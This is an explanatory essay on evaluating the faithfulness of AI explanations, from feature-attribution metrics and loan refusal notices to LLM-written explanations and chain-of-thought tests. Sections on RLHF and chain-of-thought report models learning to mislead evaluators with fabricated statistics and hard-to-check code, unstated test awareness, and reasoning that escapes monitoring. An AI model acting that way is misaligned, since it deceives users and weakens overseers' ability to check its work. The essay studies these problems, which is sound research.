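| Attribution to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. However, it does worst on sufficiency, because the model's score falls to 1 when only its two highest-ranked features remain. The attribution in the bottom row gives the most weight to two features that matter little individually, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1. The features interact, so the effects of removing them one at a time are a poor guide here to the effect of removing them together.

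The example shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these metrics is mistaken, because each tests a different claim, and requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which claim it makes. If they are right, a developer has to resolve a conflict by deciding which claim matters for the explanation's use, not by looking for the most accurate metric. The developer could be tempted to pick whichever metric favours their own method, but once they state their choice, others can question it and, with access to the model, repeat the calculation.

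### Choosing the reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply this analysis to the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. The lender must list the "principal reasons" for the refusal but need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. Nair and colleagues, researchers at Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose these reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

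The bank's procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses a version of Shapley values to compare the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant. It changes the reference applicant's factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values and records how much each change worsens the score. It then averages each factor's effect over every possible order of changes, and the notice names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. The procedure therefore depends on the same kinds of choice as a metric, whether or not anyone has defended them.

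The choice of reference applicant can change the reasons given. An applicant earning £30,000 might be far behind a strong reference applicant on income but level with people who only just qualified. If the comparison is with those people, card debt would be the more relevant reason. Nair and colleagues use a strong reference applicant in their illustration, with a favourable value on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting supports using someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of qualifying. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

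How the procedure treats factors that act together also matters. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect equally between the first two factors, because each completes the combination in half of the possible orders.

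| Factor | Share of the blame | Fall in risk score if only this factor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although changing either of the other factors would help the applicant more. The notice would also give the applicant no reason to check the record of their credit use for errors.

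Ranking factors by the right-hand column would cause a different problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, neither would be blamed. Erasure tests failed in the same way on a model from Zhou and colleagues that responds to either of two inputs.

The model used all four factors, so a notice could name any two of them without inventing a reason. The accuracy requirement in the credit rules does not determine how to divide a joint effect among them. Shanklin and colleagues assess the options by considering what an applicant needs from the notice, such as a chance to correct errors. A metric may therefore depend on a judgement about users even if no user sees it.

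### Metric scores and human performance

A well-chosen metric might still be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps anyone. Nguyen and colleagues scored heatmaps from two methods by how well they matched hand-drawn boxes around the objects, then compared these scores with how accurately their lay participants judged a classifier's labels. For GradCAM heatmaps of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the scores correlated weakly with participants' accuracy, between 0.15 and 0.22. All the other correlations, including those for photographs of dog breeds, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

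Nguyen and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink automatic metrics, but overlap with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The analysis also included only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether a better-placed heatmap helps people catch a wrong label, which most developers would want to know.

Colin and colleagues used faithfulness metrics. Their participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the classifier's output on new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, and combined the results of three rounds. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

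In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves that non-experts find very hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

| Heatmaps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
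| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Simple gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM was the most useful method for exposing the husky classifier's reliance on the background and had the lowest score on ImageNet, where no method helped. None of the faithfulness metrics predicted which methods would be useful or when. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that discusses the study, reports negative correlations between faithfulness and usefulness on the first two tasks and suggests that making explanations more faithful may sometimes make them less useful. Six methods are too few to support that conclusion, since a large correlation among six points can easily arise by chance.

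Colin and colleagues predicted failures more successfully from a heatmap's complexity and from how hard it was to tell what mattered in the highlighted area. A heatmap over a dog's face shows where the important pixels are, but the classifier could be responding to the ears, the fur or the colour.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation using ratings, tests of users' abilities and mathematical metrics. The three kinds of evaluation gave different results. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods, GradCAM improved users' abilities most, and Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics. Some metrics were related to users' understanding, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected. Guided Backpropagation is also one of the methods whose heatmaps barely changed in Adebayo and colleagues'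 test, which is a reason to doubt the metrics as well as the heatmaps.

### Faithfulness and understanding as different properties

Supporters of metrics can reply that faithfulness and understanding are different properties, so a metric could measure the first perfectly without predicting the second. Colin and colleagues make the same distinction. A full list of a network's weights is entirely faithful, but nobody could learn much by reading it. An explanation has to be both accurate and readable to help someone predict a model's behaviour, and a faithfulness metric measures only accuracy.

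Comparisons between methods also make any effect of faithfulness hard to see, because the heatmaps look different too. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, found that other types of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps, so participants may struggle to use even an accurate one. As Baer and colleagues' experiment showed, faithfulness can help users even if a method's metric score doesn't predict how much the method will help them.

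This reply protects a metric only if separate evidence shows that the metric measures faithfulness. Users' performance can't provide that evidence, because on this view performance and faithfulness are different things. Tomsett and colleagues, whom Shanklin and colleagues cite, applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for heatmaps and found that they did not all measure the same notion of fidelity, which casts doubt on some of them. Planted answers offer a better check. When only the watermark could have informed the model, a sound metric should score an explanation that highlights the watermark above one that highlights the bird.

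The reply also limits what a developer can claim. If a bank's attributions score well on a suitable metric, the bank has evidence that they describe its model accurately. It would still need to test them with applicants before claiming that refused applicants could understand them or use them to decide what to do next.

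## Explanations written by language models

A bank that wants applicants to understand a refusal could have a language model write the letter. The letter would probably be easier to read than a chart of scores, but harder to check. A heatmap can only mark parts of the input, but a written explanation can mention anything. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists this as one difference between the two formats and adds that people find written explanations more plausible. A language model that had never seen the bank's model could write a sensible letter that attributes the refusal to the applicant's income, another that attributes it to card debt, and a third that approves the loan.

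The shoppers who judged fake reviews strongly preferred ChatGPT's reasons to highlighted words, and a supporter of human-centred evaluation could count that as a success. But if a model can write an equally good reason for any answer, readers' approval of the reason is very weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

### Reasons for either answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT tested how such reasons affect people's beliefs. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each of a set of true and false news headlines, so one of the two completions argued for the wrong answer. After filtering out irrelevant and repetitive text and checking the facts and logic by hand, they kept 28 headlines, each with one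 honest and one deceptive explanation.

In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating a statement, they saw the AI's feedback and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the effect came from the label, but the explanation added substantially to it.

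Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The rating scale could also explain the difference. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so wrong feedback has more room to change the rating. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the comparison between deceptive feedback with and without explanations is stronger evidence.

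People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation did not logically support its conclusion, but the difference was not significant for true headlines. Scoring high on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, which is another reason not to assume that knowledgeable readers can judge explanations reliably.

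These explanations were about the world, since they gave reasons why a headline was true or false. The researchers had fixed each label through the wording of the prompt, so even the honest explanations did not describe what had produced the label. A participant could have learned something true about the news from an explanation that was unfaithful to the AI.

### Training on human ratings

GPT-3 wrote misleading explanations because the researchers' prompts led it to. Ordinary training might unintentionally have a similar effect. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a language model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. If raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both get the same reward.

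In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, with a reward model based on either people's judgements of similar arguments or data from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbots' replies.

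In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests.

New evaluators then judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

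| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, and evaluators did worse than that after the first kind of training. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

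Training improved the model's arguments in ways unrelated to correctness. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with fabricated statistics, which persuaded an evaluator. The trained coding model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

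As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward was the cause, because the same training procedure was much less harmful with a better one.

Herman predicted that a research field would drift towards persuasive explanations over many rounds of publication. Wen and colleagues' result is a version of this drift within a single language model. It also complicates the simple selection model described earlier, in which users always give the same weight to faithfulness. Evaluators became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones as training favoured what they approved, so a rating collected after training was less informative than one collected before it.

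However, this evidence concerns only the correctness of answers. Nobody tested whether the arguments described how the model had chosen its answers. Both models were also small and are now old, and evaluators given more than a few minutes might have caught more mistakes.

### Testing a model's stated reasoning

Many language models now write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read it to look for errors or bad intentions, but this works only if it reflects what drove the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its interpretability team wants to find problems such as differences between a model's stated reasoning and "what it's actually doing".

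Researchers have often tested for such differences with hidden cues. For example, they might add a note to the loan application saying that a senior manager has already refused it. If the note changes a language model's answer from approval to refusal, but the written reasoning mentions only income, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

This test works only when the cue changes the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models follow such cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores the manager's note shows good judgement, but researchers can't tell whether it would have admitted using the note. Tests that look for mistakes in the reasoning have the same problem, because more capable models make fewer mistakes. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues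 quote, Anthropic wrote that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on catching a model out. It is a form of counterfactual simulation with four steps:

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two recorded details.
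3. An observer who knows the first answer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers the question about the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The measure is called *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have improved. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, that is a rise of 9 out of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30 per cent. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent gives the same gain. A negative gain means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

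The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Five other language models served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the observers read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

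Mayne and colleagues found that some explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the leading companies' models and about 15 per cent for the smallest model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to object to the explanation.

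The gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. The misleading explanations did not generally look like attempts to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

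An explanation might help an observer predict a model's behaviour only because it is sensible. Reading that high blood sugar suggests diabetes, for example, could improve predictions about almost any competent model. To examine this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Models that observers predicted | Gain with the model's own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
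|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's explanations of its own decisions were better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small, since an explanation from a model that had not made the decision provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

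That figure could mean that different models weigh a patient's details in much the same way, in which case the borrowed explanation may accurately describe both. Or the model's own explanation and the borrowed one may both describe how any well-informed person would approach the task, and help only because the model usually does the same. The second reading is less reassuring because such an explanation would fail when the model departs from common sense, as the pneumonia model did when it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

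The models had no obvious motive to misreport their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the favourable result would hold for a model that did. An average gain also doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is sound. No people took part, so we don't yet know whether a loan applicant or a doctor could use these explanations as well as the five language models did. Not all the remaining error comes from the explanations, though, because a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question can't be predicted perfectly.

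In an additional analysis, they measured explanations from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of its training. Faithfulness appeared to increase during post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. This suggests that training a model to be useful doesn't inevitably produce the result Wen and colleagues found, though it doesn't contradict their findings, because post-training covers more than human ratings.

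### Explanations of other models

A language model can also explain a model other than itself. In *agentic* explanation systems, it chooses among tools such as SHAP, runs them on that model and puts the results into words, so users don't have to interpret charts. But if a tool's output is unreliable, the language model may turn it into a coherent, confident-sounding explanation.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this risk. They trained three AI players for Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. One player sought diamonds, one collected as many items as possible, and one avoided attacking monsters. Because the players behaved differently, general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain what a particular player did. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, with questions such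 as why the player made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

The researchers score an explanation's faithfulness by having a language model derive five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the game and the action the player should then take if the explanation is right. The researchers make each change, run the player and count how many predictions come true. A language model also rates how informative, relevant and fluent each explanation is, without running these tests.

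Kim and colleagues compared existing approaches with their own system, FAX, which checks a draft explanation before showing it to the user. Suppose the draft explanation is that the player made a stone pickaxe because it was searching for iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX removes or rewrites the claim.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Relevance | Fluency |
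|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Adding a language model to the tools raised fluency from 0.26 to 0.99 and more than doubled the other two ratings, but did not make the explanations more faithful. A developer who relied on the three ratings would have had no reason to prefer FAX to the unchecked system, although FAX's predictions came true more than twice as often.

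FAX has an advantage in this comparison because it checks its claims by editing the game, which is also how the faithfulness score tests them. LIME may have had a similar advantage when researchers scored it on comprehensiveness. Even for the best system, which scored 0.46, more than half of the predictions were wrong. That score isn't the percentage of statements that were true, because the tests vary with the explanation. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes the player's whole strategy.

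Kim and colleagues chose a game partly because familiar tables of data can make explanations look more faithful than they are. An evaluator that can already predict diabetes from the data may guess a model's answers correctly whatever the explanation contains. Mayne and colleagues used such data. They compared the results with predictions made without an explanation, which removes much of the problem, but the success of borrowed explanations suggests that some of it remains.

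### AI judges of explanations

Researchers increasingly use language models to rate explanations. When such a judge is given only the question, the answer and the explanation, it has no more information than an ordinary user about how the model being evaluated reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness therefore also applies to ratings by an AI judge.

Many AI judges are also trained on human judgments. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiments, for example, were trained on human ratings and reproduced the raters' weaknesses. The language model learned to write arguments that scored well with the reward model, and those arguments then misled human evaluators who had taken no part in the training, so the reward model and the evaluators were making related mistakes.

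Researchers often validate a language-model judge by checking that its ratings agree with people's, as Lu and Ma did when they used GPT-4 in place of human experts. Agreement is good evidence that the judge measures plausibility as people perceive it, but it is no evidence that the judge can recognise faithfulness, because the judge and the people could agree even if neither can recognise it.

Asking the language model to reconsider its explanation doesn't solve the problem. In the Crafter benchmark, general reflection on the draft left faithfulness at 0.18, because reconsidering whether an explanation sounds right gives the model no new information about the player. The checks in FAX helped because they produced such information. It is safer to have the language model only propose a test and to get the answer from the model under study. Both 2026 studies scored their predictions this way.

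### Reading a model's internal activity in prose

Developers now receive some of their own explanations in prose, partly because models' written reasoning may be leaving more out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if everything in a chain of thought is accurate, a developer could miss the step that mattered because the model never wrote it down.

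The alternative is to look at the numbers inside the model. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents information as a long list of numbers called an activation, which people cannot read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate these lists into text using two more language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

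This training uses no human ratings, so it doesn't directly reward descriptions for pleasing a reader, but it doesn't directly reward them for being faithful either. A description could help the second model reconstruct the numbers while giving a human reader a wrong impression, for instance if the two models came to use a word in an unusual sense. Because both models start as copies of the language model they explain, the descriptions are likely to read well even when they are wrong. A developer who accepts a description because it makes sense is judging it the same way the applicant judges the bank's letter.

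Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions instead of relying on how they read. The descriptions became more informative as training progressed, and could reveal a user's occupation, for example, when the context implied it. The researchers also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers looked for support from other methods, such as varying the prompt. A description of an activation shows at most what information is present, so developers need further experiments of this sort to find out whether the model used it.

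Anthropic says that describing a model's inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey argues that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that inspect activations directly because chains of thought may become less revealing.

An earlier result shows why such methods need careful evaluation. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a small program that looks for signs of a problem in a model's activations. It was almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the errors that had emerged from training for approval. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions helped AI agents investigate a model that was also deliberately misaligned, so that success may not carry over to unintended faults.

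## Evaluations and rules that require both accuracy and understanding

A bank's refusal letter should describe the model accurately, and the applicant should be able to use the letter. Some researchers have proposed ways to check for both qualities, and standards bodies and courts have begun to ask for both qualities.

### Building a faithful explanation, then adapting it

Herman proposed a two-step process as an alternative to writing users' expectations into a formula. The researcher first builds the most faithful explanation that the chosen format allows, regardless of length, and only then adapts it to users' expertise and preferences. In the decision-tree example, the researcher would grow the full 40-level tree before cutting it to ten levels.

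The split reduces the need for user studies, because researchers can score the faithful version with computed metrics and run user studies only to compare adaptations of it. They also keep a record of what the explanation contained before anyone tried to make it more appealing.

However, Herman sets no limit on how much accuracy the adaptation may give up. In the refused applicant's attribution, income, card debt and the new job count against the applicant by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03, a total of 0.23. A letter that names income and card debt covers 0.20 of this, or 87 per cent. Suppose applicants in a trial dislike hearing about their debts, so the bank names income and the new job instead. The letter now covers only 65 per cent, although both reasons are true. The bank can calculate this loss because it has the faithful version, and before the trial it could require every letter to cover at least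 80 per cent.

Such a limit is only as reliable as the measure it uses. For example, a limit based on agreement with the model's predictions would have allowed Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading bail explanations. It is safer to test the claims in the final letter against the model, as FAX does with its drafts, and to list in advance any factors, such as race, that the adaptation must never remove.

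The faithful version also needs its own test, because Herman defines it as the most faithful explanation *for a given format*, and some formats suit a model badly. A list of separate scores, for example, is a poor fit for a model whose factors interact.

### Testing the parts separately and together

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose a more detailed division between the algorithm that extracts information about a model, the chart or text that presents that information, and the communication with the user, which may include follow-up questions. Researchers would test the algorithm mainly by computation and the presentation with users, in the setting where people will use it.

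Sokol and Vogt compare this to software engineering, where programmers test components alone, then in groups, then as a complete program, and finally against users' needs. The bank's tests in this table are illustrations.

| Software test | Possible equivalent for the refusal letter |
|---|---|
| Unit test (one component) | Does the attribution method find a clue that researchers planted in a test model? |
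| Integration test (several components) | Does the letter name the factors with the largest scores? |
| System test (the whole program) | If someone changes the application as the letter suggests, does the model approve it? |
| Acceptance test (users' needs) | Can refused applicants use the letter to decide what to do next? |

Testing this way helps a developer find a fault. If applicants draw the wrong conclusion from a letter, the attribution may be wrong, or the letter may describe a correct attribution badly. Sokol and Vogt add that people may reject a correct explanation either because the model relies on an accidental pattern or because their own beliefs are mistaken, and a developer needs to know which. In their view, an effective but incorrect explanation is dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one is a wasted effort.

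Sokol and Vogt are less convincing about when developers can skip user studies. They say a new method for producing counterfactuals needs only computed tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. But they warn that the results of user studies often don't carry over to new settings. Xuan and colleagues also found that counterfactuals can confuse people. The content matters as well as the format, since "earn £15,000 more" and "pay off your card" are both counterfactuals but may not be equally useful to an applicant. Sokol and Vogt acknowledge that their framework doesn't prescribe a procedure.

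### The Dagstuhl seminar

In spring 2025, twenty researchers, including Sokol, met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to design reusable experiments for evaluating explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarises the outcome.

The group put technical checks first, arguing that an explanation should be mathematically sound before researchers test it on users. It recommended separately measuring how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do, then comparing the two, because overconfident people may use the system too much and underconfident people too little. It also distinguished trust from reliance, since a person can follow a system's advice without trusting it.

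The right criteria depend on the purpose. For someone auditing a hiring system, the group considered it important that explanations are faithful and stable and cover as many cases as possible, but not that they improve users' decisions. For a developer trying to improve a model, users' satisfaction matters less.

The seminar did not settle how to measure faithfulness. Stumpf and colleagues report that the literature contains many definitions, each leading to different tests. One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. Another, Peter Clark, described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. He called such an explanation "faithful" if the model's answers to questions affirm the explanation's facts and inferences. That would not be enough under the seminar's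 own definition, which concerns how the model actually makes decisions.

The participants also sketched an experiment for intensive care. A nurse with one free bed chooses which of ten patients to admit, sees an AI's ranking, and may then change the choice. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also see a counterfactual or a feature attribution. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Researchers record correct choices, overreliance and ratings. In an optional task, nurses predict the AI's ranking.

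If the nurses did better with an explanation, this design couldn't show whether the explanation's accuracy had helped. They might have done equally well with an inaccurate one, or done better only because reading made them take more time.

### A study with four versions of the explanation

Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret, one given a placebic explanation and one given a deliberately degraded explanation. Shymanski and colleagues used a placebic control, and Baer and colleagues used a degraded one.

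Suppose the bank wants to know whether feature attributions help its loan officers. It takes applications for loans it made before it had the model, so it knows who repaid. Every officer sees the model's prediction and its confidence, plus one of the following:

| Group | What the officers also see |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Placebic | "The model assessed this application against its lending criteria" |
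| Degraded | The real scores attached to the wrong factors, so income might have the score for the new job |
| Real | The attribution as the method produced it |

The degraded charts have to look as sensible as the real ones. A chart in which a clean payment record counts against the applicant would get low ratings because it looks absurd, so the study would be measuring plausibility. Researchers could first ask people who know nothing about the model to compare the charts, then discard any degraded chart that those people find less reasonable than the real one.

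The researchers then take four measurements:

1. *Faithfulness.* Before recruiting anyone, they score the real and degraded attributions with a suitable metric, such as faithfulness correlation. If the degraded version doesn't score clearly lower, something is wrong with the metric or the original attribution, and they should fix it before continuing.
2. *Prediction of the model.* Officers study 20 cases with their version of the explanation, then predict the model's output for 20 new applications without any explanation. Some of these combine a high income with a poor postcode, to catch anyone who has confused the two factors.
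3. *Detection of errors.* Officers see more predictions with explanations and accept or reject each one. The researchers count acceptance of right and wrong predictions separately. Some wrong predictions should have a cause that an officer could find, such as a mistyped income, because no explanation can reveal that a borrower would later fall ill.
4. *Ratings.* Officers rate their satisfaction and understanding before they learn how well they did.

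Different patterns of results would lead to different conclusions.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Officers do best on both tasks with the real version and rate it above the degraded one | The explanation helps, and ratings carry some information about its accuracy |
| Officers do best with the real version but rate the degraded one as highly | The explanation helps, but ratings don't reveal its accuracy |
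| All four groups do equally well, but explanations of every kind raise ratings | Officers like having an explanation but gain nothing measurable from its content |
| The real and degraded versions help equally, and more than the placebic one | Something they share helps, such as the list of factors, but the accuracy of the scores doesn't |
| Officers do worse with the degraded version than with no explanation | They rely on the scores, so an inaccurate explanation does harm |
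| The real version improves prediction but not error detection | The explanation teaches officers how the model behaves, but not when it is wrong |
| With the real version, officers accept more right *and* more wrong predictions | The explanation increases overreliance, whatever it does for overall accuracy |

The most worrying combination would be a degraded explanation that harms decisions and still gets high ratings, because the bank would receive no complaints.

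### Why ratings have to fall

The degraded group also shows how much a developer can learn from approval. Suppose a developer thinks an explanation is equally likely to be accurate or degraded, and then one user approves of it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is accurate becomes

*a* ÷ (*a* + *d*)

where *a* is the share of users who approve of accurate explanations and *d* is the share who approve of degraded ones. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59 per cent of participants said they understood the AI when the heatmaps were fully correct, and 37 per cent said so with the worst heatmaps. One such answer would raise the probability from 50 to 61 per cent. If 95 per cent of users approved of both versions, it would stay at 50 per cent, and the developer would have learned nothing from an apparently excellent rating.

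Averaging many people's ratings makes a small difference easier to detect. But the developer still has to know what ratings a degraded version would get, and can only find out by testing one.

A fall in ratings is necessary but not sufficient, because it shows only that these users noticed this kind of error in this format. They might miss another kind. The bank should also repeat the study with a model that has a known fault, such as relying on postcode. The real explanation would then look odd, and the degraded one, which gives income as the reason, would look sensible. If ratings rose when the explanation got worse, the bank would know not to use them to look for faults.

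By the usual calculation, the study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of half a standard deviation, and about 175 in each to detect a fall of 0.3. Showing that two sets of ratings are equal to within 0.3 standard deviations would take about 190 per group. Few banks could spare that many loan officers, so researchers might have to use volunteers, whose results may not apply to officers.

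### NIST's separate principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats accuracy and understanding as separate requirements. In its report NISTIR 8312, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
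- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a clear but false explanation could satisfy the first two principles. They added explanation accuracy to rule this out, and they distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision.

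Phillips and colleagues also recognise that accuracy and understanding can conflict, so they allow different measures of accuracy and don't set a minimum. A tornado warning, for example, gives almost no detail about why forecasters issued it, but it is short enough for people to act on quickly.

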